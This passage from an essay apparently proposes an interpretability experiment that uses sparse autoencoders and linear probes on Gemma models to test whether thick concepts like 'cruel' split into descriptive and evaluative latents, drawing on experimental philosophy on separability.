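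"Cruel" was one of the classifier's four errors. It missed narrowly, since a score of 0.57 was enough for "rich" to count as evaluative. A low score could mean that a word evaluates weakly or only in some contexts. "Truly" also has other uses. For example, a "truly rich" person can be one who meets a very high standard of wealth. The classifier gave "lewd", which philosophers often discuss as a thick term, only an 8% chance of being evaluative. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing comparison words that are clearly not evaluative than for deciding which words are thick.

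In *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, Baumgartner (2022) tried to classify the same adjectives by the sentiment of the words joined to them with "and". This worked much less well, with an accuracy of about 62%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common class. Baumgartner also found that adjectives applied to people and animals are more likely to be evaluative than those applied to objects. If all the cruel passages were about people and the neutral ones were about fences, a latent for people could look like a latent for evaluation. Each kind of passage should therefore have about as many people and animals as the others.

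### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

Other research tests whether people can use a thick word and then withdraw the evaluation. In *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, Willemsen and Reuter (2021) gave 779 people statements in which a speaker called someone's behaviour cruel, for example, but added that she was not saying anything negative about it. Participants rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

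For comparison, some participants rated speakers who denied part of a word's meaning, such as one who called something a couch but would not say that it was furniture. The average rating was 7.33. Others rated speakers who withdrew something they had only suggested, such as one who said that Zoe ate some of the cookies but added that they did not mean she had left any. The average for these was 3.04. Thick words applied to behaviour averaged 6.64, with 8.05 for "cruel" and 6.23 for "generous".

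The evaluation therefore behaves much more like part of a thick word's meaning than like an ordinary conversational hint. This doesn't settle whether description and evaluation can be separated, because inseparabilists would expect a contradiction, and so would separabilists who put the evaluation in the word's meaning. Willemsen and Reuter add that some pragmatic accounts are also consistent with the results, such as those on which a speaker presupposes the evaluation.

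They also found a difference that no theory had predicted. Negative words averaged 7.29 and positive ones 5.98, so it is easier to call someone generous without praising them than to call someone cruel without blaming them. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020), an earlier paper by the same philosophers, tested possible explanations, and social norms seemed a better one than intensity. Participants agreed more strongly that a speaker who meant nothing negative should have avoided the negative word (6.9 out of 9) than that a speaker who meant nothing positive should have avoided the positive word (5.8). The negative words were not more intense, since participants rated the positive words as more strongly positive than the negative words were negative.

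*Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference* (Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by what people expect of each other. Most people expect a minimum of honesty and kindness, so calling someone honest for doing what anybody should do conveys little praise. They expect no such minimum of cruelty. In the experiments, participants took positive words to convey much more praise when the behaviour exceeded expectations than when it only met them.

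This matters for SAEs because separate latents add less to the training loss when a description often occurs without its usual evaluation. If ordinary text contains many uses of "generous" with little praise and few uses of "cruel" without blame, generosity should separate more easily than cruelty. An experiment could test this on all twelve of Willemsen and Reuter's thick words, from "honest" (5.12), whose evaluation was easiest to withdraw, to "cruel". If the words separated in roughly this order, the cause might be how often people use them without the evaluation rather than a difference in how the concepts are built. Contradiction ratings don't measure how often such uses occur, so the researcher would also have to count them in a sample of text.

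### Which public dictionaries would work?

The best public resource is a set of SAEs from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), trained partly so that others could study feature splitting. The set covers layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at six widths, doubling from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. The sparsity penalty takes the same values at each width, so a researcher can change the width while holding the penalty constant.

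However, the dictionaries differ in training as well as width. The narrowest was trained on 4 billion tokens and the other five on 8 billion, so comparing those five is fairest. Lieberum and colleagues also released dictionaries of about a million latents for these layers, but trained them on 16 billion tokens with a different range of penalties.

The narrowest of these public dictionaries has 16,384 latents. A cruelty latent could already have formed from separate parts by that size, and the dictionaries would then show only the combined latent. Leask and colleagues started at 768 latents in their GPT-2 experiments on composition. A researcher should therefore train some smaller SAEs on the same layers, perhaps with 1,024 to 8,192 latents, which takes relatively little compute.

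*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer set of SAEs. For four layers of each Gemma 3 model, it includes SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, at three sparsity levels. It includes extra random seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity. The SAEs use Matryoshka training, which favours general latents and so reduces the pressure to merge description and valence. They make a useful second test, but if the result differed from Gemma Scope's, we could not tell whether the language model or the training objective was responsible, because both have changed.

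Sparse autoencoders for other model families come in fewer widths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Two widths are enough to check whether a single change from one width to another recurs in a different model.

### Passages and measurements

The passages should vary description and evaluation independently, as far as English allows. The table shows the results to expect if the dictionary has one latent for inflicting suffering and another for condemning what somebody did.

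| Passage | Latent for inflicting suffering | Latent for condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| A man whips a chained dog, and the narrator is appalled | Active | Active |
| A surgeon operates before the invention of anaesthesia | Active | Inactive |
| An accountant steals from a charity | Inactive | Active |
| A family loses its home in a flood | Inactive | Inactive |
| A man paints a wooden fence | Inactive | Inactive |

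The flood passage serves the same purpose as the word "homeless". A latent active on both the theft and the flood probably represents bad events in general. That would still be an evaluation, but of what happens to people rather than what they do. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of cruelty requires this distinction.

The experiment could also usefully include the whipped dog with a narrator who reports the scene coldly or enjoys it, though this case is harder to interpret. If the condemnation latent stays active, it may reflect an evaluation of the man that is independent of the narrator's, or only a learned association between whipping and disapproval. If the latent becomes inactive, it may track the narrator's attitude. The surgeon and the accountant are therefore the more important cases.

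Half of the cruel passages should contain the word "cruel" and half should not, because a latent that is active only on the word tells us little about the concept. The experiment would then proceed as follows at each width:

1. Use half of the passages to find the latents that best distinguish cruel acts from everything else, bad acts from harmless ones, and inflicted suffering from its absence.
2. Use the other half to measure how often each of these latents is active on each kind of passage.
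3. Train a linear probe to detect condemnation using only passages like the theft, and apply it to the cruel acts. If the probe detects condemnation there while the general latent is inactive, absorption is a likely explanation.
4. Remove each latent's contribution in turn. Check whether the model condemns the act less, and whether it can still tell new cruel acts from acts that are not cruel.

The researcher should decide in advance what counts as separation, because with hundreds of thousands of latents to choose from, a pair that seems to fit would be too easy to find. For example, the condemnation latent might have to be active on at least 70% of the thefts and at least 70% of the cruel acts, but on at most 10% of the surgery passages.

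### What else could produce the same pattern?

Sparsity is the most obvious confounder. Peng and colleagues found that a general latent may disappear when too few latents can be active at once, so the experiment should test each width at several sparsity levels. A fixed penalty does not guarantee the same number of active latents at every width, so the researcher should also compare dictionaries matched on that number. Using several random seeds would show how much the results vary between training runs. Outside the one combination covered by Gemma Scope 2, this would mean training more SAEs.

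Word frequency could also produce a misleading result. "Cruel" is much rarer than "bad", so a small dictionary may have no latent for cruelty. Its latents for suffering and badness would then be active on cruel acts, and a cruelty latent would appear at a larger width. To measure the effect of rarity, one could track an ordinary descriptive combination about as common in the text, such as wooden ships. If a wooden-ship latent replaced separate latents for wood and ships at about the same width, the change would not be specific to thick concepts.

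A randomly initialised model would be another useful control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. Such a model has learned nothing about cruelty, but different words still produce different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "cruel". Their later paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), recommends routine comparisons with randomised models. If the full procedure found separate latents for description and condemnation in a random version of Gemma 2, the result for the real model would probably reflect the wording of the passages.

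Even with these controls, the absence of a latent is weak evidence about the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This is the main reason for including the probe and the removal test.

### Four possible outcomes

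If cruelty stays **fused at every width**, a cruelty latent is active on the whipped dog but not on the surgery or the theft, and no general condemnation latent is active alongside it. This result would not establish inseparability, though an inseparabilist might hope for it. In the worked example, a dictionary learned exactly this latent from a model that had separate directions for description and valence, as long as innocent pain was rare. The probe could help distinguish such a model from one in which the two are inseparable. If a probe trained only on thefts and broken promises also detects condemnation in cruel acts, the model represents something that those acts share with other wrongs, whether or not the SAE has a latent for it.

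The cruelty latent might split only into latents for subtypes, such as cruelty to animals and cruel jokes. This is the most likely result, judging by what researchers have seen with other concepts, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether any of these kinds of cruelty has separable descriptive and evaluative parts.

**Cruelty could separate at small widths and fuse at large ones.** The whipped-dog example would then activate one latent for suffering and another for condemnation in a small dictionary, but only a cruelty latent in a large one. If the control for rarity rules out the simpler explanation, this would be good evidence that the fused latent is a compound, like the one for a blue square. A researcher could check this by stitching the cruelty latent into the small dictionary. If that improved the reconstruction of cruel passages, the latent would carry information the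 small dictionary lacks, perhaps the agent's motive or the link between the suffering and the badness.

**If the latents are separate throughout**, both are active on the whipped dog at every width, while only the descriptive latent is active on the surgery and only the condemnation latent on the theft. The sparsity penalty discourages this result, so something in the model or the text must favour it strongly. If the model could also still recognise new cruel acts after the condemnation latent was removed, the description would be enough to identify them, as Hare expected. McDowell would expect the model to start making mistakes. Such mistakes would not refute separabilism, because on Elstein and Hurka's analysis the evaluation also helps to determine which acts are cruel.

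In the removal test, the SAE latent may capture only part of how the model represents condemnation, so a model that could still recognise cruelty might be using the rest. A safer test would also remove the probe's direction and check that the model had become worse at recognising condemnation in other passages.

### How much would each outcome show?

The four outcomes differ greatly in how much they should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment: the model represents cruelty with separate directions for description and valence, or it has a single direction for cruelty that does not divide. The percentages below are invented, but they reflect the tendency of ordinary SAE training to produce fused latents under either hypothesis.

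| Outcome | Chance if the model has two parts | Chance if it has one | Probability of two parts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused at every width | 40% | 47.5% | 46% |
| Subtypes only | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Separate, then fused | 14% | 2% | 88% |
| Separate throughout | 6% | 0.5% | 92% |

The right-hand column depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio between the two chances. Fusion at every width is only 1.19 times as likely if the model has one part as if it has two, so it lowers the probability of two parts from 50% to 46%. Separation throughout is unlikely either way, but twelve times as likely if the model has two parts.

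Fusion would be stronger evidence that the model has one part if training did not favour it. Suppose that Matryoshka SAEs separated description from valence 80% of the time in a model with two parts, and 10% of the time in a model with one. A failure to separate them would then be 4.5 times as likely in the one-part model, and would lower the probability of two parts from 50% to 18%. This is a good reason to use Gemma Scope 2 or to train Matryoshka SAEs on the Gemma 2 layers. However, if an SAE design tends to create general latents even where the model has none, the 10% figure would be higher, and finding a general latent would be weaker evidence of two parts.

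These probabilities are about one language model. The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the concept itself, which is what the philosophers disagree about, because a model might learn two directions that help it predict text even if inseparabilists are right. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of using two parts if separabilism is true and a 50% chance if it is false. With the ordinary SAEs in the table, separation throughout would then raise the probability of separabilism from 50% to only about 57%, and fusion at every width would lower it to about 49%. Someone who thinks models closely follow the structure of human concepts would choose figures further apart than 70% and 50% and learn more from the experiment, but they would need an argument for that view.

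### Shapelessness or sparsity?

Subtype splits may seem to support shapelessness, the claim that nothing purely descriptive unites cruel acts. If a large dictionary had latents for cruelty to animals, cruel jokes and cruel punishments, but no latent that was active on all three, cruelty would seem to be the sort of scattered collection that McDowell described.

The sparsity penalty should produce the same pattern even for concepts with a clear shape. For example, the general latent for words that start with S failed to fire on "short" because of absorption. A cruelty feature could break up for the same reason.

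The pattern also fits shapelessness less well than it seems to. Inseparabilists think that cruel acts have their cruelty in common, so they would expect a competent model to represent it somehow. If the model had no representation that covered all the subtypes, the natural conclusion would be that it had learned several separate concepts and not the concept of cruelty.

Comparing "cruel" with a descriptive word would be a good first step in telling the two explanations apart. "Wooden" applies to chairs, ships and spoons, which are all made of wood. One could choose kinds of wooden thing about as common as the kinds of cruelty and see whether their shared latent disappears at the same SAE widths. If "wooden" split as quickly as "cruel", the sparsity penalty would be enough to explain both. If a shared latent for cruelty returned when the SAE could use more latents at once, that would also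 point to absorption.

The researcher could run a more direct test without the dictionary by training a probe on several kinds of cruelty, such as cruelty to animals and cruel punishments, and testing it on a kind left out of training, such as cruel jokes. The passages without cruelty should include harmless jokes and deserved punishments, so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting the topic. The researcher could then repeat the test after removing the directions that distinguish good from bad in other passages.

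If the probe worked on the new kind even without that evaluative information, the model would represent something descriptive that the different kinds share, which would count against shapelessness. If the probe worked only with the evaluative information, the result would fit shapelessness. If it failed in both cases, the model might have no general representation of cruelty, or the representation might be too complicated for a linear probe.

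None of these results would be decisive. Shapelessness is a claim about cruel acts, and a model can fail to represent a pattern that exists in them. If a probe succeeded, inseparabilists could reply that it had detected suffering, which they may regard as evaluative. A probe could also succeed by detecting overlapping resemblances between the kinds of cruelty, even if no single feature is common to all of them.

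Including "funny" would make the test more informative, because Blackburn thinks cruel acts share a descriptive feature but funny things do not. He would expect a probe without evaluative information to recognise new kinds of cruelty more reliably than new kinds of humour. A general inseparabilist would expect it to do badly on both. The sparsity penalty gives no reason to expect either result, because the probe uses the model's activations, not the dictionary.
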